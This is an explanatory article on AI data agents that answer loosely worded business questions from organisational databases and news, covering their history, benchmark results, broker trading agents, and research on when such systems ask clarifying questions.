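# AI systems that answer poorly defined questions from large bodies of data and make decisions for organisations

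## What these systems do and how they developed

Organisations increasingly ask AI systems questions in ordinary language, which the systems answer by searching the organisation's own records and sometimes the news. Typical questions are which customers are about to leave, why sales fell in March, or whether anything in today's news is a reason to sell a share. Many such questions are poorly defined, meaning that different reasonable readings lead to different answers. Some of these systems also act on what they find by sending a message, changing a record or placing an order. The technology combines older software for querying databases and for reading newswires with the language models that companies began to adopt widely in 2023.

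*Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a sales department: "Which leads from last quarter should we follow up on?" A lead is a person or firm that has shown some interest in buying. To answer the question, a system has to interpret it, find the data, combine them, judge each lead, and then either recommend an action or take it.

### From a question to an answer

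"Last quarter" may follow the calendar or the firm's own financial year. Following up may mean a phone call this week or a place on a mailing list. "Should" is the hardest word to interpret, because the analyst has not said whether she wants the leads most likely to buy, the ones worth the most money, or the ones nobody has phoned yet. A colleague would ask her or guess from knowing her, and software can also ask or guess. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes a system that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, built for its own staff. When an instruction is unclear, the system asks the user a clarifying question, and if no reply comes it picks a default and carries on. For a question about business growth that names no dates, it may assume the last seven or the last thirty days. That choice can determine the answer, because a firm may have shrunk over the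 last seven days but grown over the last thirty.

Once the question's meaning is settled, the system has to find the data. A database is an organised store of records that programs can search. Most business databases consist of tables, with a row for each customer or sale and a column for each property, such as a name or a date. In the example, the leads are in the software where the sales team logs its contacts, while the transcripts of phone calls with those leads are in a separate document store. Organisations often split their data like this. Ma and colleagues cite surveys in which 72% of organisations reported keeping data in separate silos and 82% reported that the silos disrupt important work. Choosing the right table within a single store can also be hard. Xu and colleagues quote an OpenAI employee who complained of similar-looking tables, some of which include logged-out users and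 some of which don't.

To get records out of a database, a person or program sends it a query, a precise instruction in a formal language. The most common such language is SQL. A query for the leads might read:

```
SELECT name, phone FROM leads
WHERE created_on BETWEEN '2026-07-01' AND '2026-09-30'
```

The database returns the name and phone number of every lead added to the table between July and September. The query defines "last quarter" as those three months, but nothing in it represents "should".

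Next the system has to match the leads with the calls. Two databases often identify the same thing differently. Ma and colleagues give the example of a book that appears as bid_123 in one table and bref_123 in another, which a program looking for exact matches will miss. A person or a program must then read each transcript and decide whether the caller was ready to buy or just being polite. Language models, which are AI systems trained on text that produce text, including database queries and program code, made this step cheap. They can turn a ten-page transcript into a label such as "wants a quote". Ranking the labelled leads also requires knowledge of the business, such as the fact that the firm loses money on small orders, and that knowledge may exist only in a sales manager's head.

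In the last step, the system either gives the analyst a ranked list or acts on the list itself by writing to the leads or booking the calls. If it sends the letters without anyone judging the individual cases, the firm has delegated the decision to the system.

A language model alone cannot do most of this, because it produces only text. Developers therefore place it inside an agent, a program in which a language model chooses steps, calls tools and uses the results until it gives an answer or takes an action. A tool is a function that the model calls by writing a request in a fixed format. The surrounding program runs the function and returns the result to the model as text. Ma and colleagues gave one of the agents they tested only four tools: list the databases, query a database, run a Python program and return the answer. A data agent is an agent that answers questions in ordinary language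 by querying an organisation's databases and documents.

The cycle of request and result can repeat many times. In tests by Ma and colleagues, the agents averaged about 13 to 30 tool calls per question, depending on the model, and one averaged 159 on its hardest question. Much of this is trial and error. When an intermediate result has zero rows, for example, OpenAI's agent looks for a faulty match or filter and tries again.

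Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. The one that Ma and colleagues built, the Data Agent Benchmark, has 104 questions over 17 collections of data, and every question requires at least two databases. Each agent tried each question five times. If *c* of *n* attempts are correct, the score is

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to pick *b* things out of *a*. This is the chance that *k* attempts drawn at random from the *n* include at least one correct one. For *k* = 1 it reduces to *c*/*n*, the plain share of correct attempts. The best of three agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, reached 57% on pass@1 and 70% on pass@5. An organisation that asks once, or that asks five times and cannot tell which of the five answers is right, is closer to the 57%. These were leading models in the spring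 of 2026 and newer ones may do better. In the other direction, the checking scripts accept a response that contains the right answer along with wrong material, which flatters the agents somewhat.

The benchmark also leaves out the kind of question it starts from. Ma and colleagues excluded open-ended queries such as "why are my sales going down?" because they have no single stable answer to check against. Where reviewers disagreed over a question's wording, the team rewrote it until only one answer remained. The question about leads would not have been included in its current wording. The 57% figure therefore measures how well agents do after a person has removed the ambiguity.

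### Decision support, plain English and dashboards

For most of the computer's history, people did nearly all of this work themselves. Business computers of the 1960s kept accounts and printed reports at fixed intervals. In 1971 G. Anthony Gorry and Michael Scott Morton, two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, which sorted management decisions into a grid. One axis ran from day-to-day operations to long-range strategy, and the other from structured decisions to unstructured ones. A decision is structured if someone can write down a complete procedure for it, as with reordering stock, and unstructured if nobody can, as with choosing which research to fund. Gorry and Scott Morton adapted this distinction from Herbert Simon's work on how people solve problems.

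Gorry and Scott Morton observed that most existing systems served structured decisions, while the decisions that mattered most to managers were less structured. They called programs that would help with these "decision support systems". The word "support" reflects the division of labour, in which the computer retrieves and calculates and the manager supplies the judgement. In Scott Morton's field study of the late 1960s, marketing and production managers used a display screen to work out a joint production plan for laundry equipment, and the machine recalculated as they changed the figures. A sales manager with such a system could have listed last quarter's leads by region and size, then decided for herself which ones to call.

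She would also have needed a specialist, or a command language, to get the list. To remove that obstacle, Larry Harris, a mathematics professor at Dartmouth College, built a research system in the 1970s called ROBOT, which accepted ordinary English questions about the contents of a database. In 1975 he co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Corporation to commercialise the idea. Its product for mainframe computers, INTELLECT, was on sale by 1981, and in 1983 it became the first software from an outside vendor that IBM sold. INTELLECT started with a lexicon of only about 400 words and automatically added the words and names in the customer's database. If "Boston" appeared in a column of cities, the program could treat Boston as a city without having a dictionary entry for it.

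INTELLECT automated the translation of questions into database queries, as long as the database had columns for what the question concerned, such as "Which leads in Boston came in last quarter?" A program of this design could not answer "Which leads should we call?" because no column corresponded to "should". Harris kept working on the problem for decades. In 1988 he co-developed a system that drew logical inferences from database records, and in 1994 he founded a company, later known as EasyAsk, that brought English questions to personal computers.

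From the 1990s, most firms instead copied records from their operational systems into a central store, called a data warehouse, and had analysts build standard reports and dashboards from it. A dashboard is a screen of charts that updates automatically from the data. Vendors sold this combination as "business intelligence". Its strength is that an analyst settles a poorly defined question in advance. The analyst decides once what an "active customer" is and writes the query once, so everyone in the firm sees the same number.

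That only helps with questions that someone foresaw. A manager with a new question has to write a query or wait for an analyst to do it, and new questions are common. In *QueryGPT*, Johnson, Busch and Khune (2024) reported that the data platform at the ride-hailing company Uber handled about 1.2 million interactive queries a month, about 36% of them from the operations organisation. They said each query took around ten minutes to write. Xu and colleagues reported that finding the right table can be among the slowest parts of an analysis at OpenAI.

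### Software that reads the news

An organisation might want to ask about text as well as databases. For many firms, the most valuable text was the newswire, the continuous feed of stories that an agency such as Reuters sends to its subscribers. In the late 1980s the Carnegie Group, an American AI company, built a program for Reuters that sorted stories into several hundred subject categories using word patterns its engineers had written by hand. The program replaced people in the dull job of labelling stories, but did nothing more with the text.

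Extracting facts from the stories was harder. From 1987 the US military sponsored a series of contests, the Message Understanding Conferences, in which research teams ran their programs on the same set of messages. In the 1991 and 1992 rounds, the messages were reports of terrorist attacks in Latin America, and each program had to fill in a form with the attacker, location, target and weapon. These contests were benchmarks in the sense described above, with answer keys made by people. The form was the important part of the design, because it meant that a person had decided beforehand which facts were worth having. The program looked for those facts and ignored the rest of the story.

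By the mid-2000s, Reuters and Dow Jones were selling trading firms news in a form that programs could use directly. Each story came with a precise time stamp and codes for the companies and subjects it covered. News analytics also turned the text into scores, for example for how relevant a story was to a given company and how favourable its tone was. A trading program could then follow a rule such as "if relevance is above 0.9 and tone is below −0.5, sell".

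Rules of this kind let machines act on news stories well before anyone built agents on language models. The machines acted fast, and no person looked at the individual story. The danger of this became clear in 2013, when share prices plunged for some minutes after hackers posted a false report of explosions at the White House on the Associated Press's Twitter account. People still decided what counted as a reason to sell, but their decision was fixed in two thresholds. With a language model, a fund needs no thresholds, because it can describe its concerns in a sentence and have the model compare each story with that description. Norway's sovereign wealth fund now uses language models to screen news about companies.

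### Language models write the queries

Uber's QueryGPT, first proposed at a company hackathon in May 2023, shows what changed for databases. Its first version, as described by Johnson and colleagues, illustrates the basic technique. The program turned the user's question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compared this with similar lists for 7 tables and 20 sample queries, and fetched the 3 tables and 7 queries that came closest. It then gave the question, tables and queries to a language model, with notes on Uber's vocabulary and on how to handle dates, and the model wrote the SQL.

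This worked for seven tables, but accuracy fell as the team added more. One cause was that a question such as "Find the number of trips completed yesterday in Seattle" does not much resemble a table definition or SQL, so the comparison fetched the wrong material. Another was that some tables had more than 200 columns, and describing one could take 40,000 to 60,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), when the largest model then available accepted 32,000.

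After more than twenty versions, the team had split the job into smaller tasks. One call to a language model assigns the question to a business area, such as trips or advertising, so that the search covers only that area's tables. Another proposes tables, and the user confirms or corrects the list. A third removes irrelevant columns. Johnson and colleagues found that the models did well when each had one small task, but they still invented tables and columns. Errors that produced no error message were more troublesome. For example, a query that filters for trips with the status "Finished", where Uber's data use "Completed", runs but returns nothing, which a hurried reader could take to mean that there were no trips.

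QueryGPT returned SQL with an explanation and left the user to run it. OpenAI's agent, which Xu and colleagues described in January 2026, runs its queries itself, inspects the results, revises its approach and writes up the findings. It can also draw on the company's chat messages and documents for context. When asked why the use of connectors had dropped in December, it replied that usage had been undercounted because of a logging fault that began on 13 November, whereas a dashboard would have shown only the drop. The agent also stores users' corrections for later use. In one pair of screenshots, it had worked on a question about daily users for more than 22 minutes without this memory, and took 1 minute 22 seconds with it.

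The number of people who rely on such systems is less clear than published figures suggest. Ma and colleagues write that QueryGPT handles over 1.2 million queries a month, but Johnson and colleagues give that figure for Uber's entire data platform. In September 2024, QueryGPT was in limited release to some operations and support teams and had about 300 users a day. Ma and colleagues also describe an agent at OpenAI "used by thousands of employees". Xu and colleagues report that the company's data platform, which holds 70,000 datasets and more than 600 petabytes (600 million gigabytes), has 3,500 internal users, but they do not say how many of them use the agent. VentureBeat put the agent's reach at 4,000 employees in a headline and quoted Emma Tang, one of the people behind it, as saying "Almost every team in the company uses it." Heavy use at OpenAI is plausible, but the exact number of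 users is uncertain.

There is even less evidence of benefit. About 78% of QueryGPT's users said it took them less time than writing a query from scratch, and Uber estimated that the time fell from ten minutes to three. Neither figure measures how often the queries were right or whether they led to better decisions at Uber. Xu and colleagues describe how OpenAI continually tests its agent on a set of questions with expert-written queries, but they do not publish the agent's score. Saving time on queries helps analysts, but it is weak evidence that the firm makes more profit.

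### Agents that place orders

Data agents mostly leave a person to act on their answers. In 2026, retail brokers, the firms through which individuals buy and sell shares, let AI agents trade in customers' accounts. These customers are mostly not organisations, but the example is useful because the brokers have published their rules in detail and an order to buy or sell is an unusually clear case of an AI system acting on its answer.

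In November 2025, the American broker Public began letting customers describe an index in words, for instance shares below a certain price-to-earnings ratio that are also "tariff resistant", and have AI assemble it for a yearly fee of 0.49% (Axios, *Public launches AI-powered brokerage*, 2025). Which companies are tariff resistant is a poorly defined question, because the answer depends on interpretation. On 31 March 2026, Public started to offer agents that watch the market and trade on a customer's written instructions (Dharap, *Public Introduces AI Agents for Automated Portfolio Management*, 2026). The customer confirms the instructions once, after which, Public states in its terms, "we will not alert you in advance of any pending Transaction".

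Other brokers connect to the agent a customer already uses through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard, originally from the AI company Anthropic, that lets AI applications reach outside programs. The broker runs a server that offers tools for tasks such as reading the account's holdings or preparing an order, and the customer's agent calls them just as a data agent calls a database. In May 2026 Robinhood (2026) opened its platform to outside agents, at first only for shares and in an account separate from the customer's other holdings. The company warned that an agent may place orders "without your direct input on each transaction". By June the practice was common enough that two members of the US House of Representatives, Foster and Sherman (2026), requested information about it. Their concerns included investor protection and the duties of brokers.

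In *Best Brokers for Agentic Trading*, written for a commercial review site, Inskip (2026) tested the connections using funded accounts. Seven of the 14 brokers she covers ran such a server by November 2026, all introduced that year. The brokers differ most in whether a person has to approve each order.

| Broker | Does a person approve each order? | Limits on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive Brokers | Yes by default; no under its Autonomous Trading option | Autonomous orders use only cash that the customer sets aside |
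| Webull | Yes through the broker's own server; no if the customer runs the server | The customer can cap order size and list the permitted shares |
| Robinhood | Optional, and off by default for outside agents | Trades only in a separate account, but can read all of them |
| Public | For its own agents, once, when the customer approves the strategy | No cap that the customer can set; separate account optional |
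| tastytrade | Each order needs a trial run, which an unattended agent can clear by itself | Default cap of $50,000 on buying power |
| Moomoo | Optional | Trades in the customer's main account |
| TradeStation | Yes, always | Permissions already on the account |

Robinhood advertises trade approvals "turned on by default" on its product page *Put institutional power to work*. Inskip found that this holds for the agents built into Robinhood's own app, but that customers have to switch approvals on for outside agents.

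The rules have also changed quickly. Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools* once said "Instructions never become orders automatically." The firm now offers an option under which they do, which Inskip dates to 21 October. To qualify, a customer must first approve at least ten AI-drafted orders over two weeks. The AI can then trade without approval, but only in a separate part of the account funded solely with cash the customer has moved there. It cannot borrow or sell short (sell borrowed shares in the hope that their price will fall). If the customer withdraws permission, pending orders stay in force.

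Interactive Brokers suggests several instructions for this option, including "Close any stock position that falls 15% below my cost basis." A trading program of 2006 could have carried that out, since the rule depends only on a price and a percentage. Robinhood's examples include an agent that follows the semiconductor industry, watches for new companies and analysts' upgrades, and regularly shifts money "toward the strongest opportunities". No price or percentage determines which opportunities are strongest, so the agent has to judge. The customer is asking it another form of the question about leads and authorising it to act on its own answer.

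Uptake has been high for a new product but low for the industry. finanzen.at's *Would You Let an AI Agent Trade Crypto for You?* (2026) reports Robinhood's statement that more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents by the autumn, and that the agents used the company's tools nearly 30 million times a day. That is roughly 200 uses per account per day. Most are presumably look-ups of prices and holdings, since the figure covers every use of a tool, not only orders. In its operating data, Robinhood (2026) counted 28.7 million funded customers at the end of September, so about one in 190 had an agent account. The company's count does not show how many of those accounts trade regularly, or whether they make money.

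Organisations cannot yet use the most permissive of these arrangements everywhere. Interactive Brokers, for example, restricts autonomous trading to individuals and excludes accounts that belong to organisations or that an adviser manages for someone else.

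## What makes a question poorly defined

A loosely worded question is poorly defined only if its different readings lead to different answers. For example, "last quarter" can mean the last calendar quarter or the last financial quarter, but in a firm whose financial year follows the calendar, both cover the same dates, so nobody needs to ask which one the manager meant. When the answers do differ, the remedy depends on what is missing. The user may only have to pick a meaning or supply a date, but sometimes she has to work out a goal that she does not have yet.

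### Ambiguity, missing details and unstated criteria

An ambiguous question has two or more distinct meanings. *Asking but Missing* (Hu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Which districts had the most withdrawals?" A bank manager who asks this may mean the largest number of withdrawals or the most money withdrawn. A district where customers, such as students, make many small withdrawals could rank high by number but low by amount. Names can also be ambiguous. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) gives the question "Who is Ben Stone?", which has several answers because several characters share the name. Similarly, if a firm has two customers called Ben Stone, a question about what Ben Stone owes could refer to either of them. To resolve an ambiguous question, the user only has to choose from a short list of meanings.

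An underspecified question has one meaning but lacks a detail that the answer depends on, usually a period, a population or a measure. "How many customers did we lose?" has no starting date, and it is unclear whether people on free trials count as customers. The missing detail can be a single number. Dutta, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Evaluation of Language Models for Data Analysis*, describe a question about whether the budgets of low-budget horror films are related to their ratings. The question has no cut-off for "low-budget". With a cut-off of $1 million, the correlation is about −0.13, which means almost no relation, but other cut-offs give other values.

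*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines what people leave out of their questions. For two weeks, three junior researchers put questions from their own work to a deep research agent, which searches the web and writes a long report with citations. When a report disappointed them, they rewrote the question and tried again. In 176 cases the final question contained information that the original lacked. It added scope, such as a period or a place, in 45% of these cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer, such as a criterion for comparison, in 33%. Three people are a small sample. The cases also come only from questions that had first produced a disappointing report, so they don't show how often people omit such information.

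Other questions depend on unstated criteria. Even with a clear period and a complete list of leads, nobody can answer "Which leads are good?" without a rule for ranking them. Suppose one lead has a 60% chance of placing a $2,000 order and another has a 5% chance of placing a $50,000 order. A salesperson who needs a sale this month should call the first, but the second is worth more on average ($2,500 against $1,200). The manager may never have put this trade-off into words, and she can't settle it by supplying one value, as she could with a missing date.

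There is no sharp line between a missing detail and an unstated criterion. *Beyond Correctness* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) classes "rank the products" as underspecified because the request omits what to rank by and in which direction. If the manager can reply "by revenue, highest first", only a detail was missing. Researchers also use the labels loosely. Su and Cardie, for example, treat a missing year as a kind of ambiguity.

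### Problems whose goal emerges during the search

In an ill-structured problem the goal itself is unclear at the start, and people work it out while they look for a solution. Herbert Simon, whose distinction between kinds of decision Gorry and Scott Morton had adapted, approached the idea from its opposite. According to Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, a problem is well structured to the extent that it meets these conditions:

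1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a machine could apply it.
2. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state it might reach or consider on the way.
3. The solver can represent the moves between states, including moves that it might consider but that the rules forbid.
4. The solver can represent anything it might learn about the problem.
5. If the solution involves acting on the world, the representation predicts the effects with complete accuracy.
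6. All of this takes a practicable amount of computation and search.

Reordering stock comes close to meeting Simon's conditions for a well-defined question. His example of a poorly defined one is designing a house. At the start, the architect has no test for a correct design, and no list could contain every shape and material he might think of. He builds models partly to notice things he missed in the plans, but the finished house may still have faults that the models didn't reveal, such as a leaking roof.

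For example, a manager asks, "What should we do about falling sales in the north?" At first she wants to recover the sales. Then she finds that northern customers cost more to serve than they pay, and she now wants profit, perhaps with fewer customers. A clarifying question on the first day could not have revealed this goal, because she did not have it yet.

Simon argued that there is no real boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems. Even chess, with its fixed rules, involves both. Choosing a single move is well structured, because a program can maximise a score for the position. But the score only approximates the chance of winning, the opponent replies in unexpected ways and moves can't be taken back, so the player has to keep redefining the problem over a whole game. Simon concluded that most problems in the world are ill-structured and become well structured only as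 someone prepares them for a solver. Reed (2016), in *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*, returned to this account after four decades of further research and supported Simon's claim that the same principles of information processing apply to all problems, though they apply differently as problems become less structured.

An organisation's question can change its meaning during this preparation. For example, someone replaces "Which customers are we about to lose?" with "Which customers have not ordered for 60 days?", because a database can answer the new version exactly. Like the chess score, the new version is a stand-in, and it misses the customer who orders every week while negotiating with a competitor. Staff can look up the substitution behind a dashboard, but a data agent makes a new substitution for each question. Hu and colleagues point out that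 a user who receives only the answer cannot see the choices behind it.

A question can also be poorly defined because the people involved want different things, even after thinking it over. In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, the planning scholars Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber (1973) wrote about "wicked problems", a term that fits such cases. They argued that a society with many different values has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of fairness, so a social policy cannot be correct or false in the way a calculation can. "Which branches should we close?" can be a problem of this kind. Shareholders may want to close the least profitable branches, while staff may want to keep those in towns with no other jobs, and customers those in towns with no other bank. A company differs from a society in that its board has the right to choose among these goals, but its choice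 does not make the other parties wrong about what they want.

### When it pays to ask

A system that receives a poorly defined question can put a clarifying question to the user or it can guess. Suppose its likeliest reading has probability *p* of being right, acting on a wrong reading costs *L*, and asking costs *c*, mostly in the user's time. If the user's reply settles the matter, asking costs *c* for certain, while guessing costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average. The system should therefore ask when

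*c* < (1 − *p*)*L*.

Suppose a firm is about to post an expensive offer to "last quarter's leads", and its system considers two readings of that phrase equally likely. Mailing the wrong people would waste $20,000 (*L*), and asking a manager which reading is right would take up $50 worth of their time (*c*). Guessing would cost 0.5 × $20,000 = $10,000 on average, so the system should ask. It should guess only if the probability *p* that its reading is right is above 1 − *c*/*L*, which is 99.75% here. If a mistake cost only $60, guessing would cost $30 on average, which is less than the cost of asking.

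Asking which reading was meant is worthless when every reading leads to the same action. If all the leads came from one trade fair in September, and September falls in both the calendar quarter and the financial one, the firm posts the same letters whichever quarter was meant. A wrong reading then does no harm, so *L* is zero. This can be true even when the readings give different answers. Suppose a customer brings in $40,000 a year by one definition of revenue and $45,000 by another, and the firm assigns an account manager to everyone above $30,000. The customer gets an account manager either way. An agent can sometimes check this by running the query under each reading, and then ask only if the difference would change what the firm does.

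The formula assumes that all mistakes cost the same. When some cost more than others, the most likely reading may be the wrong one to act on. Suppose an employee tells an agent to "clear out the old customers". There is a 90% chance that she wants their records deleted and a 10% chance that she wants them taken off the mailing list. Deleting the records by mistake would cost $100,000, while taking people off the list by mistake would cost $1,000 in repeated work. Acting on "delete" would therefore cost an average of 0.1 × $100,000 = $10,000, and acting on "mailing list" an average of 0.9 × $1,000 = $900. If the agent has to guess, "mailing list" is the better choice even though it is the less likely reading. Asking the employee which she meant is worth up to $900, the average cost of making that guess.

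Many requests leave several points unspecified. If a system has to settle four points and guesses each correctly with probability 0.8, independently of the others, it gets all four right 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the time. If the user clarifies three of them, this rises to 80%, and the system can raise it further only by asking about the fourth.

Real systems do not know *p* or *L*, but developers can train them to recognise useful questions. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small language model to ask questions on behalf of an agent. They rewarded each question by how much the exchange raised the model's probability for the user's true goal, which the researchers knew:

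*R* = (1/*n*) [log P(goal | conversation, question, reply) − log P(goal | conversation)],

where *n* is the length of the goal in tokens. A question that leaves the model no wiser earns nothing, and neither does silence.

The test tasks were simulated customer-service requests to a shop and an airline. Across five agents, the success rate rose by 3.7% on average, with 0.3 extra steps per task. In one comparison, before training, the small model asked roughly four questions per task, and success fell from 15.4% to 14.9%. After training, it asked 1.3 and success reached 17.8%. These are small gains on 165 tasks, but they are some evidence that the choice of question matters more than the number. The reward has no term for *L*, so a question also scores well if it separates two readings with the same practical consequence.

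### How often models ask, and what they miss

By default, language models mostly guess what an ambiguous question means. Su and Cardie tested ten models on 1,000 general-knowledge questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly flagged between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. When given only the question, the models nearly always answered it. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made the models more accurate but even less likely to ask. That is worrying for data agents, which always work with retrieved material.

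The gap between 60–80% and 5% somewhat overstates how often the models detected ambiguity without raising it. Most of them also labelled many clear questions ambiguous, so part of their success at spotting ambiguous questions came from applying the label often. Their instructions were to answer, which discourages clarifying questions. The models were also old by 2026, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the strongest.

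Wen and colleagues found similar behaviour in three agents that write research reports, one of which ran on the newer GPT-5.4. They took detailed questions from three benchmarks, removed the scope, the technical terms or the stated preferences, and scored each report against the needs expressed in the original question. Removing all three kinds of detail cut the average score by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and benchmark. Some loss was inevitable, since the agents could not know what the researchers had deleted, but they rarely asked for clarification. The GPT-5.4 agent did so in 13% to 18% of runs on the barest questions, and the other two in 2% or fewer. In most runs the agents gave no sign of noticing that anything was missing.

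The share of citations that supported the claims attached to them did not fall significantly when the questions became vaguer. In one example, the original question was about an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsil operation. When the question left out the operation, the agent wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A manager who checks the references in such a report could find that they support its claims, even though the report answers a different question.

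Stating an assumption did not prevent the losses either. In three of four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more than reports by agents that had noticed no gap in the question. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents notice only the worst gaps, which are also the hardest to fill by guessing, so the comparison does not prove that stating assumptions does harm. Stating an assumption at least lets the reader see which question the agent answered.

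Agents ask more questions in a setting designed for asking them. Li and colleagues gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 a set of 171 database questions with an average of 3.6 open points each, and had a second copy of the model play the user. The agent answered 22.8% correctly without asking any questions. When it could ask as many as it liked, it asked 2.3 per task and answered 74.3% correctly. When told to ask two questions, it answered 64.9% correctly, and when told to ask ten, it answered 88.9% correctly. The later questions were much less useful. Of the nine or ten it asked when told to ask ten, an average of 4.8 concerned a point that mattered, 2.9 concerned side issues, and 1.8 had no answer in the task description. The absolute accuracy figures are inflated because Li and colleagues kept only tasks that the agent could solve once it had every clarification.

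A long conversation doesn't by itself mean that a system is good. Dutta and colleagues found that, on 1,420 data-analysis tasks, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini reached high scores in fewer turns than GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5, which were about as accurate. A stronger model may need to ask less because it is better at guessing conventional choices.

Li and colleagues also counted how often the agent was right without having asked about every open point. When it was free to ask questions, this happened in 40.4% of tasks and accounted for more than half of its correct answers. They treat these cases as a weakness, because the same behaviour would have been an error if the user had meant something slightly different. The cost formula implies that this is too strict, since an agent that is nearly certain of a harmless detail should not ask about it. But the user can't tell from a correct answer whether the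 agent had good grounds for its guess.

The agent also abandoned questions that it had planned to ask. When told to list its questions first, it planned 4.1 on average and asked 3.3. After a few replies, it tended to become confident and go straight to the query. Li and colleagues then stored the list outside the conversation, and the surrounding program blocked the final query until the agent had asked or deliberately struck off every item. The share of open points that the agent raised increased from 80.8% to 87.5%, and accuracy rose from 79.5% to 81.3%. On a second set of 225 tasks, the agent also raised more open points, but accuracy fell from 69.8% to 67.1%.

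Hu and colleagues studied the decisions that models overlook when a question is unclear. They had twelve models list what was unclear in a question about a database before writing any code. They then answered every point on the list from a reference program that produces the benchmark's correct result, and let the models write their programs. All twelve models improved, with Gemini 3.1 Pro going from 72.4% to 81.7% and GPT-5.4 mini from 37.9% to 66.4%. The researchers also traced the remaining errors of four models. For each, the largest share came from decisions the model had not listed, ranging from 38.6% of the errors for Qwen3-Max to 72.2% for Gemini.

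Even on the tasks the models failed, about 84% of their questions concerned a decision that the reference program made. In a typical failure, a model asks how to handle ties and missing values and receives correct answers, but it never asks which quantity "top" refers to and ranks by the wrong one. This is the case of the four open points with three answered, but here the unanswered point determines the result. The careful questions would probably make someone watching the exchange trust the answer more.

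Hu and colleagues treat the reference program's choices as what the user intended, which inflates the number of misses. Where nothing in the question or the data hinted at the program's choice, the models raised only about half of the decisions, and some of those choices may just reflect how a programmer happened to write the code. A language model also classified the errors by cause, and humans checked a sample. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, although the overall pattern held in all four models.

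### Whether asking can repair any question

Asking clarifying questions can repair a poorly defined question if the user knows what she means, the system notices what the question leaves open, and the people affected agree on the criteria. It is often safe to assume all three for ambiguous and underspecified questions, but less safe for the other kinds.

Users don't always know what they mean. If an agent asks the sales manager with the falling northern figures whether she cares about revenue or profit, she may sincerely say revenue and change her mind a week later. The measurements described above are of little help here because Li, Dutta, Deng and Hu and their colleagues all used simulated users or answer sources that already had the goal or a correct solution. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks leave out people who change their intentions midway and requests like "Give me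 some insights about this data."

The best reply is that a system can use drafts to find out what the user wants. The architect learns what he wants by looking at models, and the manager can look at two lists of leads and say which is closer to what is needed. The researchers in the study by Wen and colleagues did something similar when they read an unsatisfactory report and then wrote a better question. This works when drafts are easy to produce and the system waits for the user to choose before it acts. It fails when an agent has already sent the letters, and it means accepting that a few questions at the start are not enough.

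The findings of Hu and colleagues conflict with the premise that the system notices what a question leaves open. A system that doesn't know it is making a choice can't ask about it or list it among its assumptions. Sometimes the open point becomes apparent only in the data, such as when the answer depends on a fact that no one mentioned.

Developers can improve a model's ability to notice what a question leaves unclear. Inviting three of the models to raise questions increased their accuracy by between 3 and 10 percentage points. A checklist of five areas, such as which records to include and what to do when a value is missing, added another 10 to 18 points. Models may also get better at this without help. A system only needs to notice the points where a wrong guess would have serious consequences, but it has to notice a point before it can estimate those consequences. An organisation also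 has no simple way to count the questions its agent failed to ask.

Disagreement about criteria is a different kind of obstacle because better software would not remove it. Suppose an agent asks what makes a good sales lead. The sales director, who is paid by turnover, says large orders, the finance director says profitable ones, and the head of support says customers who rarely phone. Each answer is clear, but the agent's ranking depends on whom it asks. Rittel and Webber's argument applies here on a small scale, since no further fact about the leads would show that any one answer is right.

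Someone who thinks the agent should ask for clarification can reply that companies routinely settle definitions by authority, as they do for dashboards. Rittel and Webber allow talk of optimal solutions once people have imposed severe qualifications, and a chief executive's ruling that "good" means profitable is such a qualification. After that ruling, the agent's answer can be right or wrong. The agent should therefore direct its question to whoever has the right to make the ruling, who may not be the person typing. Before asking, it can also rank the leads under each director's definition. If the same ten come out on top every time, the sales team can start phoning them without waiting for the directors to agree.

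## Finding an answer in scattered and inconsistent data

A data agent can interpret a question correctly and still fail to find the answer. Ma and colleagues spent about two months studying six enterprises that were building data agents, in fields from finance to food services, and found four recurring difficulties. The data for one question was spread across several database systems. Those systems identified the same customer or product in different ways. Some values appeared only in free text. The right calculation often depended on knowledge that no database contained. The Data Agent Benchmark reproduces these difficulties with public data that the team deliberately made messier.

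### How an agent works through a question

One question in the benchmark is which English-language books in the category "Literature & Fiction" have an average rating of exactly 5.0. The agent starts by inspecting the schemas, which describe each database's tables and columns. One database has a table of books, with columns such as title, categories, details and book_id. The other has a table of reviews, with columns such as rating and purchase_id. Neither has a column for a book's language. Column names can also be misleading. For example, purchase_id identifies the book, not the purchase. Agents therefore usually look at some sample rows too. About half of the tool calls by the agent running on GPT-5.5 were for this kind of exploration. The work grows with the number of tables, and one collection in the benchmark has 2,754 of them.

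Next the agent makes a plan: find the English books in the category, collect their reviews, average each book's ratings and keep the books that score 5.0. A bad plan gives a wrong answer even if the agent carries it out perfectly. For example, another question asks which decade's books have the highest average rating, and Ma and colleagues count it as an error to average each book's reviews first and then average those averages. If a decade has one book with 100 reviews averaging 4.0 and another with a single five-star review, this method gives 4.5, while averaging all 101 reviews gives about 4.01. Someone who cares about books rather than reviews could still defend the first method. *Evals for Data Agents* (Husain, 2026), a note on a talk by Shreya Shankar, one of the benchmark's designers, reports that agents often kept to their first plan even after the data contradicted it.

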